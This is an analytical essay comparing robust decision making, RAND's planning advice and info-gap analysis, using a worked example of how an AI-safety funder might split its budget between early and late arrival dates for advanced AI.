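Scenario discovery would find two boxes in which the 60% split fails, one with an early date and A above 10, the other with a late date and B above 6.7. Because the example is so simple, the boxes contain every failure and no passes. The split passes about equally often at both dates, so a perfect forecast of AI's arrival would barely help the funder predict whether the split will pass. Better evidence about what each kind of work achieves would help much more. A perfect forecast would still be valuable for choosing a different budget.

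### Does counting futures assume probabilities?

RDM's developers usually recommend a plan that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad call this rule robust satisficing, where "satisficing" means looking for an option that is good enough. They raise two challenges to it, the first being that judging a range to be "wide" may implicitly rely on probabilities.

In the table above, the 69% budget passes most often if half the simulated futures have an early date, but the 44% budget does so by a wide margin if only a quarter do. The choice changes when early futures make up about 43% of the total, close to the break-even probability of 0.4 under expected value. A funder who generated equal numbers of early and late futures to avoid forecasting the date would in effect have given each date a probability of a half.

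Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged the connection in 1972, when they proposed an early measure of robustness. Choosing the plan with the most acceptable outcomes is the same as treating every outcome as equally likely and maximising expected value, with a value of 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for any other. The count therefore doesn't distinguish a regret of 4.1 from a regret of 40, since both are failures and score 0.

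RDM can instead count the probability distributions under which a plan's expected result is good enough. But weighting the distributions seems to lead back to a single probability. A funder who gives equal weight to the forecasts that put the probability of an early date at 0.2 and at 0.6 gets an average of 0.4, and could use that in an ordinary expected value calculation.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. The weights would be probabilities if exactly one of the distributions were correct and the funder did not know which. But the evidence about AI may be too vague to make any exact figure correct. In that case the set as a whole describes what the evidence supports, and the share of the set that favours a plan is not the probability that the plan will succeed. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Writers on RDM often call the probabilities "unknown",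 which suggests that they believe correct ones exist.

The reply also does not help someone who counts futures directly, since exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to escape in this form, which is the one that applies to the table. The carbon-tax study suggests the more open approach of showing how the choice depends on the probability and letting the funder judge. With the original payoffs, the choice changes only once, at the break-even probability.

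### Good enough or best?

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is that a concern for robustness does not by itself explain why a plan should be good enough in many cases rather than best in many cases. Martin Starr's 1966 domain criterion, which RDM's developers cite as an inspiration, instead chooses the option that is best under the largest number of possible probability distributions.

Mogensen and Thorstad's partial answer treats each distribution as a voter. Under Starr's criterion, each distribution votes only for the option it ranks first, as in most national elections. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Approval voting works better when similar candidates would otherwise split the vote.

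The two-date example shows the difference when the funder cannot divide the budget. If every probability of an early date from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, early-date work wins because it is best whenever that probability is above 0.4, which is 60% of the range. An applicant might then propose a variant of the early-date project, worth 9.5 if AI is early and 3 if it is late.

| Option | Share of probabilities under which it is best | Share under which its expected value is at least 5 |
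|---|---|---|
| Original early-date project | 33% | 63% |
| New early-date project | 30% | 69% |
| Long-horizon work | 37% | 43% |

Under Starr's criterion, the choice switches to long-horizon work, even though an early-date project is best under 63% of the probabilities. Counting acceptable results instead avoids the switch and leads to the new project. This helps a foundation, because applicants can easily split one idea into several proposals.

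The advantage depends on a fixed standard of acceptability. RDM studies usually judge whether a plan is acceptable by its regret, so a new option can make an old plan unacceptable. The project discussed earlier is worth 0 if AI is early and 14 if it is late. Adding it to the funder's list raises the 60% split's late-date regret from 3.6 to 9.6, and no budget can then keep regret within a limit of 4. By contrast, a rule that requires a payoff of at least 4 at both dates accepts early-date shares from 33% to 67%, whether or not the new project is on the list.

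Lempert and his colleagues prefer regret because decision makers want to avoid strategies that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that adding or removing a losing option should not change which option wins. They also consider regret unsuitable for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that left the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but the regret would be zero.

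Someone still has to choose the fixed standard, and it can be set too high. No split in the two-date example can guarantee more than 5.2, so every budget would fall short of a required payoff of 6 at one date or the other. Approval voting may also not be the best method, even if it is better than voting for a single favourite, because some other voting methods also avoid giving everything to the first choice and don't need a pass mark. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest remaining obstacle to justifying "good enough".

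### Framing the decision

Helgeson sees RDM and related methods mainly as a way to help people decide which options to consider and which futures to distinguish. Standard decision theory starts later, with a completed table of those options and futures. Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in constructing the table. This fits the two-date example, where applying the rules takes a few lines of algebra and most of the doubt is about the four payoffs.

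Framing can also introduce bias. Scenario discovery describes the futures that matter to one plan, usually the one already favoured, and those futures may be the wrong ones for testing other plans. An analyst can repeat the process for a different plan, but Helgeson notes that this conflicts with the usual view in decision theory that people should settle on one description of a problem before solving it.

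The process can also suggest better options. Helgeson describes a plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in which managers would expand capacity, attract more airlines in case the main carrier left, and raise landing fees for dirtier aircraft if emissions grew by more than 10%. If an AI funder's 60% split fails when early-date work is unexpectedly valuable, the funder could start with small grants and hold back some money until their results appear. This would work less well for long-horizon grants, whose results may take decades.

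Whether RDM leads to better decisions is partly an empirical question. Researchers have studied how people use its tools and what they think of them, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of the policies they were meant to improve.

### RDM studies of AI

The argument for using these methods on AI is easy to make. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that when surprises are certain, policy advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimising around a single figure.

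Actual applications are few. In the RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) used RDM to examine automation policy across thousands of possible futures, asking how governments could maintain economic growth while limiting wealth inequality as AI advances.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, applied RDM's principles to government disaster preparation without using a simulation. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class they varied three features, including whether anyone intended the harm, to cover a wide variety of cases, not just likely ones. They then rated how useful different government capabilities would be in each scenario.

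The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. Most of the five decision rules it compared ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. Almost every rule placed mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start work before agreeing on how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use.

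Mengesha and colleagues gave the scenarios no weights, but they admit that choosing which scenarios to include weights them implicitly. They cite a set of 15 American national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. The list of capabilities drawn from that set was skewed towards that threat. Their own scenarios fit a world of rapid AI take-off better than one of slow progress. A funder who used them to choose between early-date and long-horizon work would in effect be assuming a high probability of an early date.

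A more ambitious proposal, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, calls for a shared simulation that AI policy organisations could adapt to test their own plans against tens of thousands of futures. It reports no known examples of this in AI governance, and raises the concern that the organisations might be too busy to use the simulation.

None of these projects divides a budget between early and late arrival dates. Cook and Corlouer's spending model could be a starting point, since it already has about 40 inputs, roughly as many as the carbon-tax simulation. An RDM analyst could use Cook's random draws of those inputs to find the conditions under which the schedule with the best average result does much worse than another. Deciding which sets of inputs are plausible would be harder. Robalino and Lempert could reject any combination that did not fit the energy market of 1995.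 No comparable record shows how much past spending on AI safety improved the chance of a good outcome, so a funder would have to rely much more on guesses about which futures to include.

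## RAND's advice to governments on an unknown AGI date

Governments planning for AI have no record of past results to check a simulation against. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues offer advice that does not require an agreed date for AGI, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They recommend acting on some things now, watching for particular developments and changing course as the evidence comes in.

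GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote most of the report's first draft under the direction of RAND's researchers, who then checked and revised the text. This is slightly awkward, because Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, including the companies that made these models. But readers can judge the policy advice for themselves, because it rests mainly on argument.

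### Preparing too early or too late

A common argument for planning around an early date is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government is not ready, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, the government has only paid for experts and testing facilities earlier than it needed to, and both would have been useful anyway. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) adds that some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obviously urgent in hindsight.

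Sarma and colleagues also warn that premature regulation can burden start-ups more than large companies, obstruct open-source developers and hamper defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook next to a visible disaster because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument from unequal harms can also justify almost any amount of precaution, because the budget for early-date work then depends mostly on how bad a disaster the planner imagines. If neglecting the early date does a hundred times as much harm as neglecting the late one, the minimax-regret share of early-date work is 99%.

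Sarma and colleagues look for investments that are valuable whenever AGI arrives, rather than settling on a ratio for dividing resources. They list technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems and track trends, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on the assumption that AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it is not. Officials should state these assumptions openly so that they know which policies to revisit when the evidence changes.

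### What should prompt a change of policy

The right evidence to wait for differs between policies, because AI can have a dangerous ability years before it changes the economy.

| Policy area | What should prompt action | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated ability, even in an unreleased model | Skilled testers with access to unreleased models |
| Research, talent and computing | Nothing, since support should be continuous | Steady funding |
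| Jobs and education | Job losses, changes in wages and productivity | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining capacity, portable benefits |

Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines when planning for security. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it.

RAND suggests monitoring AI's performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems, its share of AI research, its effect on productivity, the cost of training new models, and abilities that matter for national security. It also says planners should revise the assumptions behind their later dates if, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

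However, they warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their significance when AI crosses them, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. A trigger can still require officials to reconsider a plan without dictating the new one, but they could satisfy that requirement just by holding a meeting. A foundation could make the trigger stricter by deciding now how much money will move once the trigger is met, unless the board votes otherwise.

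### A second decision in the two-date example

An adaptive plan replaces one fixed split with a first allocation and a rule for revising it. Suppose the funder reviews the budget in the early 2030s. If AI has not arrived, the funder starts paying for the long-horizon work it neglected and recovers half of the loss. The regret from a late date falls from 6x to 3x, where x is the share that first went to early-date work. Making the two regrets equal gives

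9(1 − x) = 3x, so x = 0.75

The minimax-regret share of early-date work rises from 60% to 75%, and the largest regret falls from 3.6 to 2.25. The break-even probability falls to 3/(9 + 3) = 0.25. Under expected value, a funder who puts the chance of an early date at 0.3 would therefore switch from long-horizon work to early-date work, but one who puts it at 0.2 would stay with long-horizon work.

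| Share of the late loss recovered | Minimax-regret share of early-date work | Largest regret | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3.6 | 0.40 |
| A quarter | 67% | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Half | 75% | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Nine tenths | 94% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The budget shifts because the funder can correct only one of the two mistakes. If AI arrives late, the funder has decades to catch up, but if it arrives early, there may be no time to do the early-date work.

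How much a funder can recover depends on how the neglected work grows. Suppose a new research field would expand by 10% a year until 2070. Founding it in 2033 instead of 2027 would leave it at 1/1.1⁶, or about 56%, of the size it could have reached, which is close to the assumption of one half. At 20% growth, only about a third would remain. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that governments should not start and stop research funding as forecasts change, because programmes take years to mature and the benefits compound. The recovery is also smaller if the funder would otherwise have spent the catch-up money on something valuable in the 2030s.

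Good indicators would justify moving some of the budget back to long-horizon work, because the funder could also correct for having spent too little on early-date work. If a warning came soon enough to recover a third of the early loss, the early regret would be 6(1 − x), the early-date share would fall from 75% to 67%, and the largest regret would be 2. But if AI came early without a warning, a funder who had chosen 67% would have a regret of 3, compared with 2.25 for one who had chosen 75% without counting on a warning.

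### Warnings that come too late

Recent AI progress gives governments little reason to count on a timely warning. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues described AI as well below expert level on the FrontierMath problems, and by September, according to Todd, it was solving 94% of them. An official who checked once a year could have missed the whole change. Sarma and colleagues say annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerged in the late 2020s. They propose an approach closer to quantitative finance, in which analysts continually update many imperfect signals.

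The signal they consider most relevant to a sudden acceleration, the automation of AI research, is also the hardest for outsiders to see. AI companies can measure it best, but they may not want to share the results with rivals or regulators. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, is redacted. Jurkovic nevertheless treats that assessment as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, and cites Greenblatt's calculation that the same speed-up occurs only around March 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. On this reading, the warning has already come, too late for a project that needs three years.

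Some preparations also have to start before there is anything to observe. Sarma and colleagues would let job losses and wages determine when a government expands its support for workers, but they note that the necessary laws and administrative systems take years to build. If AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retrained workers might find no comparable new jobs. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used 26 crisis games about economic disruption from AI to identify the capabilities and plans that participants thought a government would need. The government would have to prepare many of these before the crisis. It could pass the law and build the payment system now, then start the payments when unemployment rises, much as Britain's network planners pay for a power line's design before committing to its construction.

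Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their proposed preparations may not be ready in time if AGI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some leaders of AI companies forecast, and that most of their research agenda would not matter under the shortest timelines. They advise starting immediately and favouring actions that are quick to carry out. Favouring quick actions is sound, but starting immediately does not help a five-year programme if AGI arrives in two years. The case for starting such a programme has to rest on the chance that AGI arrives later, as with Ord's book.

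### Do "no-regret" steps exist?

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps" on which a national strategy could build. Policy writers usually call a step "no-regret" if it is worth taking however events turn out. The term is much stricter in decision theory, where the step must be at least as good as every alternative in every possible future.

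In the two-date example, both kinds of work do some good at either date, so both would count as "no-regret" in a loose sense, and the label would not help the funder choose between them. No budget meets the strict standard, because it would have to put everything into early-date work if AI is early and nothing into it if AI is late.

The testing capacity and expertise that Sarma and colleagues recommend are meant to be useful at any date. That is a reason to consider them, but whether to fund them depends on how large the benefit is. Suppose that spending the whole budget on them would yield the same payoff, c, at both dates. A split between the two original kinds of work can guarantee 5.2, so these investments improve on that guarantee only if c is higher. If c were 4, they would be a poor use of the money even though they were equally useful at both dates. If c were 8, their largest regret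 would be 2, well below the 3.6 of the best split, though a funder who was sure of an early date would still do better with early-date work.

These steps also take a lot of money and specialists' time. Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to fund independent testing organisations permanently rather than with one-off grants. The few specialists who can do this testing could otherwise do other safety work. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, a newsletter about another article by Mazarr, lists steps such as building AI competence in government and AI skills across society, and acknowledges that "these are not small tasks". Under the shortest forecasts, some of this money would achieve almost nothing before AGI arrived.

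A newer RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", aims to keep America's options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, concludes from it that the United States would have to spend a lot of money just to do this. The strategy lists five uncertainties. They include how close the danger is, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether any one of them can gain a decisive lead. If each had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and a step that helps at both an early and a late date could still fail in many of them. For example, technology to verify international agreements is much less useful if no country will sign one.

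Other writers use more modest terms. The European think tank CFG selected twenty policies that performed well in all five of its AI scenarios, but also rated them for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post about preparing to slow the riskiest AI research, limits its proposals to activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It leaves open whether slowing this research would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate it badly. "Low-regret" also suits the RAND steps better, because they may have a cost that somebody should estimate.

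### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are less concerned with when AGI arrives than with what countries might do before then. If governments believe that the first to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage, the race itself could lead to war. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, while keeping as many long-term options as possible. It does not try to win the race or slow it down.

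This resembles a minimum standard more than minimax regret. Suppose the standard requires a payoff of at least 4 at both dates in the two-date example, and the funder could later recover half the loss from neglecting long-horizon work. The late payoff would then be 8 − 3x, where x is the early-date share. This never falls below 5, so any share above 33% would pass, rather than only shares between 33% and 67%. The standard rules out only the worst budgets, so a Rideout strategy still needs another rule for deciding how much protection to buy.

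In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) judges resilience by the benefits that remain after losses from AI accidents and misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI but loses 4 to accidents, while a second starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 2. Eight years after the first country started, both have a net gain of 48 units. Jackson expects resilience to matter most when accidents are severe and spread easily. In milder futures it mainly protects profits, so a country could spend too much on it. Planners who aim only to avoid disaster can easily overlook that possibility.

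Both proposals also depend on how fast the transition happens, though not on a particular date. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a plan for rival powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, warning that it could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The alternative it outlines assumes that the transition will be slow, with many small steps and uneven gains in power, so that a government can repair weaknesses as they appear. If the transition took only a few months, whether in 2030 or 2070, the country would have to rely on the defences it had already built.

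## Info-gap analysis, from rhinoceros conservation to a doubtful AI forecast

Info-gap analysis calculates how wrong a forecast can be before a plan stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, invented the method. Its name refers to the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to decide well. Conservation biologists, who often have to act on very poor data, have used it many times. *Managing Uncertainty in Decision Making for Conservation Biology* (Ben-Haim, 2023) restates the method for them, with satisficing as a central idea.

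### How the calculation works

The method needs a best estimate, a model that turns estimates into results, a required result, and a description of how the estimate might be wrong. This description is a series of sets of possible values around the estimate, which widen as the allowed error increases. If the best estimate of a probability is 0.5, an allowed error of 0.1 gives the set from 0.4 to 0.6, and an error of 0.2 gives 0.3 to 0.7. Ben-Haim (2009), in *Info-Gap Forecasting and the Advantage of Sub-Optimal Models*, states two conditions for these sets. Each set must contain all the smaller ones, and the set for an allowed error of zero must contain only the best estimate.

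Write α for the allowed error, U(α) for the set it produces and r for the required result. The robustness of an option a is then

robustness(a, r) = the largest α for which the worst result of a within U(α) is at least r

The decision maker chooses the most robust option, without having to say how large the error is or which values in a set are more likely. Ben-Haim also denies that the method implicitly treats all the values as equally likely, since the sets are compatible with any number of probability distributions.

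A more demanding requirement leaves less room for error, or at best the same amount. If the requirement equals the result that the best estimate predicts, there is usually no room at all, because any error in the wrong direction causes a shortfall. As Ben-Haim (2024) puts it in *Info-Gap Analysis of Estimation and Forecasting*, no model performs "as advertised". Each option's robustness curve, plotted against the requirement, slopes downwards, and the preferred option changes where two curves cross.

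### Three ways to save the Sumatran rhinoceros

By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhinoceros survived only in a few small populations in South-East Asia. In 1987 Maguire and colleagues used a decision tree to compare ways of saving it, and captive breeding had the highest expected value. But captive breeding failed to increase the number of animals, and capturing rhinos for it substantially harmed some wild populations.

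Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) reanalysed a simplified version of the problem in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*. They considered four possible causes of decline and three responses. The last three columns give the probability that a population survives for 30 years.

| Cause of decline | Probability of cause | Captive breeding | New reserve | Moving animals |
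|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

Captive breeding still has the highest expected value, but almost half of that value comes from the row for poaching. Captive breeding works very well against poaching, which has only a one in ten chance of being the cause. It does almost nothing about the most likely cause, demographic accidents such as a run of chance deaths in a small population.

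Regan and colleagues then let every number in the table be wrong by the same fraction. With an error of 20%, for example, the survival probability of 0.9 could be as low as 0.72, and the probability of demographic accidents could be as high as 0.6, provided the four causes still add up to 1. The best choice depended on the survival probability that managers required:

- If they would accept 0.07, a new reserve was the most robust option and tolerated errors of about 34%.
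- If they required 0.12, captive breeding was the most robust, although it did not tolerate much error.
- If they required 0.2 or more, no option was good enough even with perfect estimates, so they would have to lower their aim or find another response.

In the study's graph, the reserve overtakes captive breeding once the error reaches about 15%, but the printed table and formulas put the crossover at about 41%. At an error of α, the worst expected value is (1 − α)(0.195 − 0.185α) for captive breeding and (1 − α)(0.14 − 0.05α) for the reserve. At the crossover, both give a survival probability of about 0.07. The ranking still reverses, but captive breeding stays ahead for any required survival probability above about 0.07, and the reserve has hardly any advantage at 0.07.

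The study also cannot show that info-gap analysis would have saved more animals. Regan and colleagues knew how captive breeding had turned out and chose many of the numbers themselves as an illustration. Inaccurate numbers are only one of the five possible reasons they list for the failure. Another is that the four causes were not really alternatives, since the rhinoceros probably faced all of them at once.

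*Making robust decisions for conservation with restricted money and knowledge*, a later application of info-gap analysis to the Sumatran tiger, similarly found that the most robust strategy depended on the performance managers would accept, as well as on the money available and the period over which they wanted to prevent extinction.

### The two-date budget with a best guess of 0.5

In the two-date example, suppose the funder trusts the payoffs but doubts the best guess of 0.5 for the probability of an early date, which is a rough summary of conflicting forecasts. If x is the share of the budget for early-date work, the expected value at the best guess is 4.5 + 1.5x. For shares above 7/15, an early date is the better outcome, so the damaging error is an overestimate of its probability. Each unit of such error lowers the expected value by 15x − 7. The robustness is therefore

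robustness = (4.5 + 1.5x − r) / (15x − 7)

If the funder spends everything on early-date work and requires an expected value of 5, the plan's robustness is (6 − 5)/8 = 0.125, so it meets the requirement as long as the right probability is at least 0.375. The 60% split meets it as long as that probability is at least 0.3, so its robustness is 0.2.

| Required expected value | 7/15 split | 60% split | All early-date work |
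|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any error | Any error | 0.25 |
| 5 | Any error | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 5.2 | Any error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5.6 | Fails | Fails | 0.05 |
| 6 | Fails | Fails | 0 |

The 7/15 split, which maximin also recommends, yields 5.2 at either date, so its payoff doesn't depend on the forecast. It meets any requirement up to 5.2 but no higher one. If the requirement is 5.6, every budget that gives less than about 73% to early-date work fails, even if the best guess is exactly right. Of the remaining budgets, spending everything on early-date work is the most robust, but it tolerates a forecast error of only 0.05.

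The robustness ranking of the 60% split and all early-date work reverses at a requirement of 5.2. Every budget has an expected value of 5.2 at the break-even probability of 0.4, which is 0.1 below the best guess, so the robustness curves of all budgets with more than 7/15 in early-date work cross at that requirement. If the requirement is lower, moving money from early-date to long-horizon work increases robustness until the budget tolerates any error, whereas if it is higher, robustness increases as money moves to early-date work, up to 100%.

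A funder who can choose any split therefore either adopts the cautious maximin split or puts the whole budget on one date, depending on the requirement. The share is about 47% if the funder requires 5.1 and 100% if the funder requires 5.3. The 60% split that minimises the largest regret is never the single most robust choice.

### Where the target comes from

Ben-Haim regards these reversals as reasonable. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) considers the choice between a familiar technology and a new one that looks better but is less well understood. The right choice depends on what is needed. There is no reason to gamble on the new technology if the familiar one is certain to meet the need, but if the familiar one is certain to fall short, the new one cannot do worse.

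Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, apply the same reasoning to pensions. They think a saver may do better to ask which investments will provide a million dollars at retirement under the widest range of conditions than to ask which have the highest expected return. They also think that when probabilities mean little, looking for a robust and adequate result is the correct standard for a decision, rather than a shortcut for people who cannot do the calculations.

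The argument is convincing when falling short is much worse than just reaching the target. A saver may need a certain income to keep a house, and an engineer may have to meet a legal safety limit. A funder of AI work rarely has such a threshold. If the payoff is a reduction in catastrophic risk, 5.59 is nearly as good as 5.6, and the value doesn't change sharply at 5.2 either. The method also ignores the size of a shortfall. A funder who requires 5.6 and spends everything on early-date work would average only 3.6 if the right probability were 0.2, but the size of that shortfall does not lower the plan's robustness.

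Setting the target after seeing the curves would make the choice circular. A director who already favours early-date work could set it at 5.6, and one who favours a hedge could set it at 5. Regan and colleagues say that the target need not be fixed in advance, and showing a board how the choice changes with the target can be useful. The board must then justify its target on grounds other than which budget it prefers.

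With a low target, several budgets can tie. For example, every early-date share from about 44% to 50% meets a target of 5 whatever the forecast. Ben-Haim suggests breaking ties with a second measure, opportuneness, which is the smallest forecast error that would make an unexpectedly good result possible. If the funder would be delighted with 5.3, the 50% split could reach it with a forecast error of 0.1, because its expected value rises to 5.3 when the probability of an early date is 0.6. The 7/15 split could never reach it. This is a sensible way to choose between equally safe budgets, although the funder has to pick two targets instead of one.

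### When the payoffs may be wrong too

So far only the probability has been in doubt. If the rhinoceros study's approach were applied to the whole two-date example, the four payoffs and the probability could all be wrong by the same fraction, α. The worst expected value would then be (1 − α)(6 − 4α) for spending everything on early-date work, (1 − α)(5.4 − α) for the 60% split, and 5.2(1 − α) for the 7/15 split.

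| Budget | Error tolerated if 4 is required | Error tolerated if 5 is required |
|---|---|---|
| 7/15 split | 23.1% | 3.8% |
| 60% split | 22.7% | 6.3% |
| All early-date work | 21.9% | 10.4% |

At a requirement of 5, the ranking is the opposite of what it was when only the forecast could be wrong. The 7/15 split no longer tolerates every error, because its result was only 0.2 above the requirement and a small overestimate of the payoffs removes that margin. Spending everything on early-date work starts from 6, which gives it a larger margin of 1. The ranking now switches at a requirement of about 4.2 instead of 5.2.

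The payoffs of AI work are at least as uncertain as the arrival date. A funder who analyses only the forecast could conclude that the 7/15 split is perfectly safe, when it is safe only against errors in the date. Giving every number the same percentage error is also arbitrary. Someone who trusts the forecast more than the payoffs, or the reverse, should let the errors grow at different rates, which can change the ranking again.

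### Sniedovich's objections

The Melbourne mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap analysis for many years. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, disputes Ben-Haim's claim that info-gap analysis is "radically different" from earlier theories, and proves that it is a special case of maximin. The proof treats the decision as a game against nature. The chooser picks an option and an error α, and nature then picks the worst value within that error. The chooser scores α if the result meets the requirement and 0 otherwise.

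In the two-date example with a requirement of 5, a funder who picks all early-date work and an error of 0.125 scores 0.125. If the funder picks an error of 0.2, the worst-case probability of an early date is 0.3, the expected value falls to 4.4, below the requirement, and the score is 0. The best score for each budget equals its robustness. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, adds that mathematicians had known the same measure as the "radius of stability" since about 1960.

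Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that maximin can always describe an info-gap choice, but denies that the two are the same strategy. Someone using maximin has to know how large the error might be to find the best guaranteed result, while info-gap analysis starts from the result required and finds how much error it allows. Suppose a funder is sure that the probability of an early date is between 0.2 and 0.8. Maximin over that range picks the 7/15 split, but a funder who needs a result of 5.6 would still spend everything on early-date work.

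Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim is right about what people must know before they can start. Schwartz and colleagues similarly call minimax, their name for maximin, "a kind of cousin", and say it doesn't help when nobody can specify the worst case. But this defence is weak for a single forecast. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the worst case for each budget is obvious, and the funder could apply ordinary maximin without choosing a target. The defence is stronger for payoffs, because it is much harder to say how bad an error in them could be.

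Sniedovich's more damaging objection is that the analysis covers only values near the best estimate. Ben-Haim recommends the method for cases where the estimate may be a wild guess. Sniedovich argues that if the estimate is a wild guess, there is little reason to care about the values near it, and a plan that does well for those values may do badly across most of the possible range. He proves that the calculated robustness stays the same however far the full range extends beyond the values the analysis covers.

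He illustrates this with a choice between two investments and a required value of 10 per unit of money. If their estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60% in the better one and has a robustness of about 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust portfolio is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. The more hopeful guess makes the plan appear almost twice as robust. In the same way, a funder who requires 5.6 and raises the best guess from 0.5 to 0.6 triples the apparent robustness of a budget spent entirely on early-date work, from 0.05 to 0.15. If the guess falls to 0.4, no budget meets the requirement, and at 0.2 the most robust budget is spent entirely on long-horizon work. The doubtful forecast doesn't affect the choice when the requirement is below 5.2, but above that it determines which date receives the money.

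The objection can matter even with a modest requirement if the funder has only a few budgets to choose from. Suppose the funder can put either 40% or 100% into early-date work and requires an expected value of at least 5. The 40% budget has an expected value of 5.6 − p, where p is the probability of an early date, so it meets the requirement whenever p is at most 0.6. The 100% budget meets it whenever p is at least 0.375. Measured from the best guess of 0.5, the 40% budget has a robustness of 0.1 and the 100% budget has a robustness of 0.125, so the method ranks the 100% budget higher. But the forecasts range from about 0.2 to 0.6, and the 40% budget meets the requirement on every one of them, while the 100% budget fails on all those below 0.375.

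The funder could fix this by letting the error grow three times as fast downwards as upwards, which reverses the ranking. Ben-Haim's method permits uneven sets like this, but the reason for choosing one would be that low values seem more plausible than high ones, and the method was supposed to avoid such judgements. A 2013 review of ecological applications by Keith Hayes and colleagues raised this problem (quoted on Sniedovich's 2008 web page, *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*). It criticised arbitrary descriptions of error, the ad hoc use of plausibility, the sensitivity to initial estimates and the local nature of the analysis.

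Ben-Haim replies that the method is local only if the robustness turns out to be small. A plan deserves confidence over a wide range only if it tolerates large errors, and the analyst has to judge how large is enough. This is a fair answer, but it counts against most of the budgets here. The lowest forecast in the funder's range is 0.3 below the best guess. A budget spent entirely on early-date work tolerates an error of only 0.125 when the requirement is 5 and 0.05 when it is 5.6, so by Ben-Haim's standard the funder should not be confident in it. When the requirement is demanding, the most robust budget the method identifies may still be fragile.

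He also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even though nobody has calculated a probability, and he has proved this under certain conditions. It holds for the 60% split and all early-date work when the requirement is 5. Both fail only if the probability of an early date is too low, and the split still meets the requirement at some probabilities where all early-date work fails. The split is therefore at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the funder believes about the forecasts. The argument does not work for the 40% and 100% budgets, because the first fails if the probability of an early date is too high and the second fails if it is too low.

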